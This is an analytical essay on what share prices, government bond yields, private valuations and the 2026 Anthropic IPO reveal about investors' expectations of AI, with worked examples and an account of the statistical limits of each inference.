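According to Borri and colleagues, *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab, 2026) uses how companies' shares move with an index of AI shares to estimate the productivity gain that investors expect in software engineering. Software engineering suits this approach because companies differ widely in how much they spend on engineers.

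An invented example shows how returns can imply a productivity gain. Suppose two companies are alike except that one's engineering payroll equals 50% of its profit and the other's equals 10%. For every 1% rise in the AI index, the first company's shares gain 0.04% more than the second's. If AI news has doubled the index, the first company has gained an extra 4%. Let s be the share of engineering payroll that AI is expected to save permanently, and k the fraction of the saving that companies keep as profit. Then

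0.04 = k × s × (0.50 − 0.10), so k × s = 0.10

If companies keep the whole saving, s is 10%, so they can do the same work with 90% of the payroll, a productivity gain of 11%. If competition forces them to pass half the saving on to customers, s is 20% and the productivity gain is 25%. We can't tell from share prices which case is true. The answer also depends on how much of the index's rise came from AI news, and it holds only if engineering-heavy companies don't benefit from AI in some other way, such as by selling AI products.

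Such an estimate can be compared with direct measurements. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Over successive generations of coding tools, up to autonomous agents, commits (saved changes to code) rose by a cumulative 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Investors care about finished software, so releases are the fairer comparison for a market-implied gain. But commits rose six times as much as releases, so an estimate from share prices could badly understate how much the tools had improved at writing code, even if it measured the commercial gain correctly.

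## Pooling many model releases: what interest rates show

Share prices depend on which companies will profit from AI, so even a study of many releases can't fully separate improvements in the technology from improvements in companies' business prospects. The US government, by contrast, owes its lenders the same amount whichever company builds the best model, so AI should affect the interest rate on its long-term bonds mainly by changing what investors expect for the whole economy.

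A government bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying the bond at today's price and holding it until the government repays it. Prices and yields move in opposite directions. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $67.56 at a yield of 4% and $68.21 at 3.9%, so a fall of 10 basis points in the yield raises the price by about 1%. The real interest rate is the return after inflation. Investors can read it fairly directly from the yields on inflation-protected bonds, which the US Treasury issues under the name TIPS.

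### Why abundance and extinction should both raise rates

In an online essay in January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. They then developed the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will mean little to them then, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest.

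The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people mark down consumption just because it comes later. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 3% chance of extinction each year would add about 3 percentage points to the real rate.

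Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people who might be poor later save as a precaution. If v is the variance of growth (its standard deviation squared), the formula becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v

In ordinary times the last term is tiny. But suppose AI raised expected growth from 2% to 5% and the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 25 percentage points. With γ at 1, higher growth would add 3 points to the rate and greater uncertainty would subtract about 3.1, leaving the rate almost unchanged.

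Bonds still give a clearer prediction than shares do. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise both profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If γ is above 1, the discount rate rises by more than growth does, so good news about growth can lower the average share price.

Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, using survey data from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was positive in all their regressions, but changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in rates. They discarded cases where expected growth had changed by more than half a point between consecutive surveys (keeping them mostly gave similar results). Going from data like these to growth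 of 30% is a huge extrapolation. Earlier researchers, many of whom used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

The evidence on how the expectation of death affects saving is indirect. For example, when a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner. But people who expect only their own death may still save for their children, and extinction would remove that reason too.

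Growth raises interest rates only if it makes extra consumption less valuable, which it may not do. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues concede a version of this point, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell on new goods. Someone who expects AI to produce expensive life-extending treatments in 2045 has a strong reason to save for them, however rich they expect to be. Rates might also not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', since growth that lifts everybody equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. Neither exception applies to the argument that expecting extinction would raise rates.

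### How much an ordinary rate rules out

Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term real interest rates in January 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Halperin repeated the argument in a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By then the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still within its historical range. Halperin thought that rate ruled out a confident market forecast of 30% growth, but that a forecast of 5% growth would be hard to detect. Rates had risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. Borrowing by AI companies to build data centres may also have pushed them up.

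The word "confident" is important here. Suppose the real rate would normally be 2%, but investors think there is some chance that growth will jump to 30% ten years from now and stay there. With γ at 1, the 30-year real rate would be:

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 20.5% |

A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth almost nothing today if everyone will be enormously rich by then. A 20% chance of that lowers the bond's price by about 20%, which adds less than one percentage point to its annual yield over 30 years. The same arithmetic applies to the risk of extinction. A rate of 2.75% is therefore equally compatible with investors who see a 20% chance of explosive economic growth within a decade and investors who have never considered it but expect larger government deficits.

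Critics have also questioned whether rates would reveal investors' beliefs. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the original essay, argues that nobody can expect to get rich by betting on the early arrival of transformative AI, because the bet ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that winning hardly matters. An investor who believes in early arrival would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is far too small to move interest rates. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* made the related point that no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

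The objection is weaker if other investors will change their minds before the event. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by 44%, and anyone who has bet against it can spend the profit while money still matters. But the trade works only if other investors change their minds soon enough, and an investor who is right about AI can lose money for years while waiting. Long-term rates probably reflect widely held beliefs about AI but are slow to reflect those of a well-informed minority.

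### Yields around 30 releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may be easier to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. The paper measures changes in Treasury and TIPS yields over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release.

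Yields fell. The average fall was more than 10 basis points at some maturities (the time until a bond repays), and it lasted for about six weeks after the release. Andrews, who had thought that any effect would probably show growth expectations rising, called the result "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. (That article says at one point that bond prices fell, but falling yields mean that prices rose.)

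Windows this long overlap heavily. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so a trading day that year fell within nearly four of the longer windows on average. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that assumes the effects of different releases add up. They acknowledge that if some releases matter more than others, the estimate for one day of the window will include effects from other days.

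The researchers used two tests to judge whether the falls could be due to chance. One, a permutation test, replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the whole calculation. The p-value is roughly the share of 5,000 such rounds in which the random dates produced a movement at least as extreme as the real one. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if its p-value is below 0.05. The test assumes that developers might as well have chosen their release dates at random within each year.

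The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including any clusters caused by developers rushing to respond to each other. It shifts the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days and recalculates the result for each shift. If releases affect yields, the result for the true alignment should stand out from the others. The test assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period, which is debatable because the Federal Reserve was raising rates at the start and cutting them by the end. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 and uses only 22 dates.

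These are the p-values after a correction for having tested many different bonds:

| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |

Only the first is below 0.05, and the researchers' baseline is the 30-day window. For readers who would have accepted a result from either window, they suggest a further correction of doubling the smaller p-value in each row, which gives 0.078 and 0.160. The pooled evidence that yields move around releases is therefore suggestive but not strong.

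The timing is also odd, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain part of this, since the testing organisation METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But it is harder to believe that enough information leaked two or three weeks ahead, on average, to move the market for US government debt. As with the stock returns, developers may instead have timed their releases to favourable markets.

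Andrews and Farboodi checked for several such problems. GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which sent investors rushing into government bonds, but dropping that date or any other single date made little difference. Dropping some sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. The falls at long maturities also remained when the researchers controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. They ran these checks on a subset of the releases, which they had selected using a forecasting site.

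### Sorting releases by what forecasters learned

To separate good news from disappointments, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, the site whose users had been far off about the Riemann hypothesis. One Metaculus question, answered by over 1,900 people, asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. The researchers counted a release as faster progress than expected if the median forecast moved earlier around it, and as slower progress if the forecast moved later.

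Yields fell mainly around the 17 "faster" releases. In the shorter window, the corrected p-values for these releases were 0.007 in the permutation test and 0.030 in the time-shift test. No result for the 13 "slower" releases came close to significance. This contrast alone doesn't prove that the two groups differ, since one group can pass a significance threshold that the other narrowly misses. A better test is whether the releases that moved forecasts most also moved yields most. They did in the shorter window, where the rank correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and the corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. In the longer window, the correlation fell to 0.15, with a corrected p-value of 0.44.

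Metaculus is only a rough measure of news. Its users aren't betting money, and a forecast can move in a given month for reasons unrelated to the latest model. The results also depend on which question is used. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and by 0.5 points around the "slower" ones. Perhaps the "slower" releases were mildly good news rather than bad, which would explain why yields did not rise around them. But the probability was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

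### Open-weight models point the other way

The revised study's main sample contains only closed models, but the first version, from 2025, also included DeepSeek's open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) added open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI to that earlier sample, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025. By 15 trading days after a release, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was 13 to 18 basis points lower than before if the model was closed, and 11 to 15 basis points higher if it was open. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

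The difference between the two groups is the most robust part of this result. In some tests, the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The two groups' windows also overlap. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash ten days later, and OpenAI released o3-mini the day after that. A regression therefore has to use yields from nearly the same few weeks to estimate the effects of one release that supposedly raised them and two that supposedly lowered them.

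Björkegren looked for other explanations of the split. Open models tend to be less capable, but yields did not respond differently to models with higher scores on a popular leaderboard, or to models closer to the best available. Among the open models, it made no clear difference whether the developer was Chinese. If yields were responding to capability, the scores should have mattered more than the licence. Investors may instead care about who gains. A strong closed model concentrates profit in a few companies, whereas an open one lets thousands of companies build their own systems. Those companies may borrow to do so, which would push rates up.

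The two studies also seem to disagree about Metaculus. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later. But he pooled open and closed models, and if the two kinds have opposite effects, good news about each could cancel out. When Björkegren separated them, yields fell more after closed releases that moved the forecast earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi would expect, although the estimates were extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek as a check and still found that yields fell around the "faster" dates, with weaker significance. They did not report open releases separately in this check, so it doesn't address Björkegren's main finding.

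Adding open models also makes the total effect more believable. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. Björkegren points out that its estimates imply those releases together made long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the average yield was only about 4.25%.

The revised study has a similar problem. Its simplest economic model implies that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those declines total 1.47 and 2.93 points. In the first case, an investor who had expected growth of 2% would now expect about 0.5%. In the second, investors in late 2022 must have put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at 2.93% or more, which means a chance of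 at least 59% over 30 years. By the Ramsey rule, that belief alone would have added nearly 3 points to real rates, but the ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. News between releases could have reversed some of these changes in belief, but it seems more likely that the estimated effect is too large, the economic model is wrong, or both.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

If the falls are real, the simplest reading is that investors came to expect less consumption. Maryam Farboodi suggested to MIT Sloan that people may fear AI will displace workers, but added that the study has no specific evidence for this.

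A second reading is that investors came to see an extreme outcome as less likely. In these models, extinction and unlimited abundance affect bonds in the same way, because a bond payment is useless both to someone who is dead and to someone who already has everything. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors had become less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this fully explains the falls by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS. An extreme outcome would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio rose around releases for bonds of nine years or longer, so there must be another factor, possibly a fall in expected inflation. They also found little sign that greater uncertainty explains the falls. Uncertainty about long-run growth compounds over time, so it should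 lower the most distant interest rates most, but those rates did not fall the most.

Other explanations drop the assumption that everybody shares in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In this model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Other households, whose saving determines the price of safe bonds, expect to lose income and so save more. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result with a different model. In that one, a household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth before then, and interest rates rise. Both models give wealthy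 households most of the gains, so agreeing about who benefits isn't enough to determine which way rates should move.

Ricardo Caballero offers a more optimistic version, in which the wealthy save a larger share of their income than other people do. When AI makes them richer, their extra savings push rates down without anyone having to become poorer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. This last idea is the easiest to check, because it implies that the price of insurance against an American government default should fall around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in that price. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the "faster" releases, which suggests that investors were not simply reassured about the government's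 finances.

These theories disagree about which way an advance in AI should move long-term yields:

| What investors might conclude from the advance | Effect on yields |
|---|---|
| Consumption will grow faster | Rise |
| Extinction or unlimited abundance is more likely | Rise |
| Companies will borrow more to invest | Rise |
| Future consumption is harder to predict | Fall |
| Shareholders will gain while other households lose | Fall |
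| The wealthy will have more to save | Fall |
| The government will find it easier to repay its debt | Fall |

An advance could lead investors to several of these conclusions at once. If yields fall after a release, the model may be a breakthrough whose gains will go to a few people, or a disappointment that makes rapid growth less likely, so the likelihood ratio for either claim is close to 1. Andrews and Farboodi can describe some releases as good news only because forecasters on Metaculus said so. Forecasts or tests of the model are a better starting point than the bond market for judging how capable a model is.

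If rates keep moving in the same direction after further releases, whether up or down, that would still mean that investors expect AI to matter for the whole economy and not just for technology companies. The level of rates could also become informative if it rose far enough. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, a 30-year real rate of 10% would mean that investors were about 90% sure of an economic explosion or extinction. Few other beliefs could explain a rate that high, apart from a fear that the government would default.

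## Reading the valuation of an AI company

The valuation of a single AI developer reflects the profits investors expect it to make, whereas interest rates can only show what they expect of the economy as a whole. In a reverse valuation, an analyst takes the price as given, assumes a discount rate and a profit margin, and solves for the revenue that would justify the price. This method uses the level of a price rather than a change in it, so it doesn't need an event window.

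### Solving for revenue

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, applied the method to two funding rounds. In March 2026 investors bought shares in OpenAI at a price that valued it at $852 billion, when its sales were running at about $24 billion a year. In May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, when its sales were running at $47 billion or slightly more. In its simplest form, the equation is

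P = Σ Rₜ·mₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀·m₁₀·(1 + g) / [(r − g)·(1 + r)¹⁰]

P is the value of the company and Rₜ is its revenue in year t. The margin mₜ is the share of revenue left as free cash flow, after operating costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate is r, and g is the yearly growth of cash flow after year ten. The sum covers the first ten years, and the last term covers all later years. Peterson assumed that revenue grows by the same percentage every year and that the margin rises in equal steps from −10% at the start.

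The reference case uses a discount rate of 15%, a final margin of 25% and later growth of 2%. Anthropic's revenue must then reach $1.47 trillion in year ten. Working through the equation shows where the $965 billion comes from (in billions of dollars):

| Year | Revenue | Margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | −6.5% | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 186 | 4.0% | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 523 | 14.5% | 76 | 29 |
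| 10 | 1,469 | 25.0% | 367 | 91 |
| All of years 1 to 10 | | | | 253 |
| After year 10 | | | | 712 |
| Total | | | | 965 |

Almost three quarters of the value comes from profits after year ten, which means the late 2030s onwards. Those profits depend on models that nobody has built yet and on rivals that may not exist yet. To support this price, revenue would also have to grow by 41% a year for a decade.

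### How much the assumptions matter

Peterson repeated the calculation with different assumptions:

| Change from the reference case | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Final margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Both of these | $347 billion | $386 billion |
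| Five years of losses first | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
| Profits after year ten count half | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

Lowering the discount rate to 10% more than halves the implied revenue, even though the rate has nothing to do with what models can do. Also raising the margin, which depends mainly on competition and costs, reduces the implied revenue to just over a quarter of the reference case. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is therefore compatible with revenue of roughly Alphabet's 2025 total or about twice Walmart's.

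Figures from established companies help a little in choosing a margin. By Peterson's estimate, the software company ServiceNow kept 34.5% of its 2025 revenue as cash, and the consulting firm Accenture kept 15.6%. A 40% margin would therefore exceed that of a successful software company with much smaller computing bills. A 25% margin is more plausible, though the early losses may be larger than the reference case allows. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI privately projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Including a deficit of that size raises OpenAI's required revenue to $1.63 trillion.

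Doubling current sales lowers the required revenue by only 2% to 3%, but it reduces the growth Anthropic would need from 41% a year to about 31%.

### Where the revenue could come from

Subscriptions alone would fall far short of the required revenue. Peterson imagines OpenAI with 200 million paying consumers and 100 million business users, compared with about 50 million and 9 million in February 2026. At benchmark prices, those 300 million subscribers would bring in $52.8 billion a year. Customers who pay by use would have to supply the remaining $295 billion in the optimistic case, or $1.27 trillion in the reference case.

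Usage can grow much faster than revenue. On the cloud platform Vercel, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15%. Developers also share revenue with distributors. Cloud marketplaces handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales and kept about 16% of those sales in fees.

Analysts can also test a valuation by comparing the revenue it requires with the total that customers might spend. If the whole world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need 56% of it in the reference case and 15% in the optimistic one. By autumn investors were discussing values of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those values the reference case requires 107% of the $5 trillion, which is impossible. But the $5 trillion is an assumption, and if spending were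 $10 trillion, the share would be 54%.

So investors in the autumn either used less demanding assumptions than the reference case, expected a larger market, or paid too much. They may also have expected income from outside this market, such as royalties on drugs that AI helped to discover. Peterson found public signs of such plans but no terms that would let an outsider value them. Consulting would not fill the gap, because the reference case requires Anthropic's cash flow in year ten to be 34 times Accenture's.

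An analyst can therefore learn little from a valuation about the level of capability that investors expect. A company might reach $386 billion in revenue with models not much better than today's, if enough businesses adopted them and competition stayed weak. Revenue of $1.47 trillion is harder to imagine unless AI takes over much of the work people now do, but an analyst who infers from the price that investors expect this has already assumed the discount rate and margin that produce the revenue figure.

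### Why private valuations mislead

A private company's headline value is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. But its investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack, such as the right to be repaid first if the company does badly.

Suppose a start-up has 90 million ordinary shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $10 each. The headline value is 100 million × $10 = $1 billion. Now suppose the company has an even chance of ending up worth $1 billion or $200 million. If it is worth $1 billion, every share is worth $10. If it is worth $200 million, the preferred shareholders take their $100 million first, so they still get $10 a share, and the ordinary shares are worth $1.11 each. Ignoring the time value of money, $10 is a fair price for a preferred share. But the company is worth only $600 million on average,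 40% less than the headline value.

The example exaggerates the effect, since real investors rarely have such complete protection. But OpenAI's $852 billion valuation also comes from the price of preferred shares. SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to buy $30 billion of them at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion, and adding the $122 billion that OpenAI later announced for the whole round gives $852 billion.

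Some investors are also suppliers. Anthropic's May round of $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and cloud companies sell computing to AI developers. If a cloud company invests $10 billion, and the developer spends all of it on that company's computing at a 30% profit margin, $3 billion comes back as profit. The stake has really cost $7 billion, so the cloud company could pay 43% more for each share than an investor with nothing to sell. (This assumes that the developer would otherwise have bought its computing elsewhere.)

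### Spending as a signal

Companies that build AI also reveal their expectations through their spending. OpenAI had revenue of about $20 billion a year in 2025 and computing capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts. Planned data centres would bring that capacity to 9.64 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Peterson points out that, at the same revenue per gigawatt, sales would reach roughly $100 billion a year, or growth of 72% a year for three years. OpenAI would have little reason to build so much if it expected much slower growth. From there, revenue would still have to grow thirteenfold by 2036 to meet the reference case, so the building plans support only a small part of the valuation.

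Anthropic's commitments are similar in this respect. Reuters reported in September that its confidential prospectus listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. In the reference case, Anthropic's revenue over ten years totals $4.9 trillion, more than nine times as much. Anthropic could expect far less revenue and still afford these obligations, though it will presumably take on more if it grows. In November Fortune put Anthropic's total future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

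A commitment reveals more when the company would lose more money by being wrong. Anthropic must pay for about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, so that part is a costly signal. Contracts that a buyer can cancel are closer to cheap talk, and companies often announce giant data centres without saying whether the contracts can be cancelled. Many of Anthropic's own large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so they could leave while Anthropic still had to pay its suppliers.

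Even a binding contract can cost a young company less than its face value. If demand collapsed, Anthropic could not pay hundreds of billions of dollars it didn't have, and its shareholders could lose only their shares. Its suppliers would bear the rest of the loss, so their willingness to sign is also evidence, at least where they have spent their own money on chips and buildings.

Circular financing makes an AI developer's spending weaker evidence of demand. When a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on the same company's computing, the same $10 billion appears as an investment, as the developer's spending and as the cloud company's revenue. Each can be announced even if no outside customer has paid for AI. An analyst should therefore subtract the spending that suppliers financed before treating the rest as evidence of demand.

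Companies also spend on AI because of rivalry. Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion a year, and each fears that a rival with better AI would take half of it. Each would rationally spend up to $25 billion a year to prevent this, even if AI added nothing to their combined income. Their spending would show that they think AI can win customers from a competitor, but not that they expect it to enlarge the market. Adding the two budgets would therefore greatly overstate the growth they expect. Companies in earlier technology booms also overbuilt, even though their own money was at stake.

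### Anthropic as a listed company

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to list its shares, selling 980 million at $83 each. Its filings provide much better evidence about sales than funding announcements do. Revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion for all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). Fortune reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. That is slightly more than the $66 billion in the first year of Peterson's reference case. But quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the reference case requires fast growth for nine more years.

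The filings also report a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months. Much of it was a one-off charge, so the loss doesn't prove that the business is failing. Fortune attributed most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion loss to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The operating loss that quarter was only $567 million. Such notes generally become a larger liability when the company's value rises, so a huge loss of this kind can result from investors' optimism.

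Reports of Anthropic's market value disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price, whereas Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, made it $1.3 trillion. Around midday Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed $1.27 trillion at a price of $96, but also listed 7.58 billion shares, which would make the company worth only $728 billion. Dividing each value by its share price shows that the reports counted different numbers of shares:

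| Shares counted | Value at the $83 offer price | Value at the $97.17 close | Year-ten revenue needed at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 billion | $0.63 trillion | $0.74 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.29 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 18.0 billion | $1.50 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

The last column uses Peterson's reference case. The smallest count may cover only one class of shares. The largest probably includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees and holders of convertible notes. Employees' shares and options were worth $232.5 billion at the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). That is 2.8 billion shares, so employees can't account for the whole gap of 4.8 billion between the two larger counts. The largest count is usually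 best for a reverse valuation, because everybody with a claim to shares will divide the future profits.

Anthropic's first-day gain of 17% was ordinary, though it looks more impressive beside that day's 2.3% fall in the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares. The economist Jay Ritter's long-running count puts the average first-day gain for American listings at a little under 19%. The gain isn't an abnormal return in the usual sense, because it is measured from the offer price, which a company and its banks choose and often set low to be sure of selling all the shares.

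Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $97 within half an hour, EconoTimes reported. Using the largest share count, that drop reduced the company's market value by about $260 billion. Anthropic had sold only about 5% of its shares, so a small group of eager buyers could strongly affect the price.

### Three announcements in seven trading days

Soon after it listed, Anthropic made three announcements that could in principle have changed investors' view of its models. On 23 November it released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own proof soon afterwards, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. On 2 December it published a counterexample that settled the invariant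 subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

| Date | Anthropic's close | Change on the day | Nasdaq Composite | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November | about $83 to $91 | fell during trading | +6.5% | VP ≠ VNP |
| 25 November | $82.79 | unclear | Nasdaq 100 −1.0% | |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | rose | |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.4% | Training delay |
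| 2 December | $111.8 | at most +5.0% | Nasdaq 100 −0.6% | Invariant subspaces |
| 3 December | $121.0 | +8.3% | little information | |

Some of these closes are estimates. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the close for 30 November. The two closes before it are calculated from that price and the daily gains in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The 25 November estimate matches the $82.79 that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies* (2026) showed shortly after the market closed. The December figures come from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) and its report of the previous day's record close.

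The range for 23 November is rougher. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) wrote that the shares slid that afternoon while the market soared, and suggested the supply of shares as a possible reason. The shares fell 9% the next morning, to below the offer price, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026).

If the shares also ended 23 November lower, they did at least 6.5 percentage points worse than the index on the day of a major mathematical proof. That would not show that the proof did harm. The index rose because Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, which had little to do with Anthropic, so subtracting the index's return only adds news about Nvidia to the measurement. The proof also gave Anthropic no obvious commercial advantage, since OpenAI had a proof too.

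The rise on 30 November is large, but its direction is hard to interpret. If investors paid for faster progress in AI, a delay should have lowered the price. They may have been relieved that Anthropic was spending more cautiously, or thought that only a company with a comfortable lead could afford to wait. They may also have hoped that voluntary restraint would head off stricter laws; Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) mentions fears of tougher rules after the Democrats' election victories. The delay may also have had little effect on the price, since Anthropic had already gained 11% in the previous session and other AI-related shares also recovered on 30 November, with Seagate up 10.6% and Micron 6.7%.

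An analyst would need to know the hour the invariant subspace result appeared, because the shares were already 5.7% above their opening price at 10:20 that morning, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). Including the next day would capture a slower reaction, but by then investors were also weighing whether recent advances threatened current encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

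In a rough significance test, the result for 30 November depends on σ, the share's normal daily noise, which nobody can yet estimate well. There were only nine daily returns between the first close and 3 December, and excluding the event day leaves eight for the estimate. With so few, the cutoff for the test statistic rises from 1.96 to 2.31. If σ is 8%, which fits the size of the moves in the table, a one-day difference from the index must exceed 18 percentage points to be significant. The difference on 30 November was 14.4 points, so it falls short. If σ is 6%, the threshold is just under 14 points and the same move narrowly passes.

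Eighteen per cent of $1.75 trillion is more than $300 billion, so a mathematical proof could have added $100 billion to Anthropic's value without being detectable in these prices. Averaging the price moves for the two mathematical results doesn't help much, because the shares did worse than the index on one day and probably better on the other. The threshold for an average of two events is also still about 13 points.

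A reverse valuation of the same prices gives implausible results if it assumes that only revenue forecasts changed. Between 25 November and 3 December, the shares rose 46%, which added about $690 billion using the largest share count. To explain that rise in Peterson's reference case, investors would have had to raise their forecast of Anthropic's yearly revenue in the mid-2030s by $1.1 trillion within five trading days. With no change in the forecast, a fall in their discount rate from 15% to 12.5% would have had the same effect. Investors who had panicked earlier in the month and then calmed down could easily have changed their discount rate by that much.

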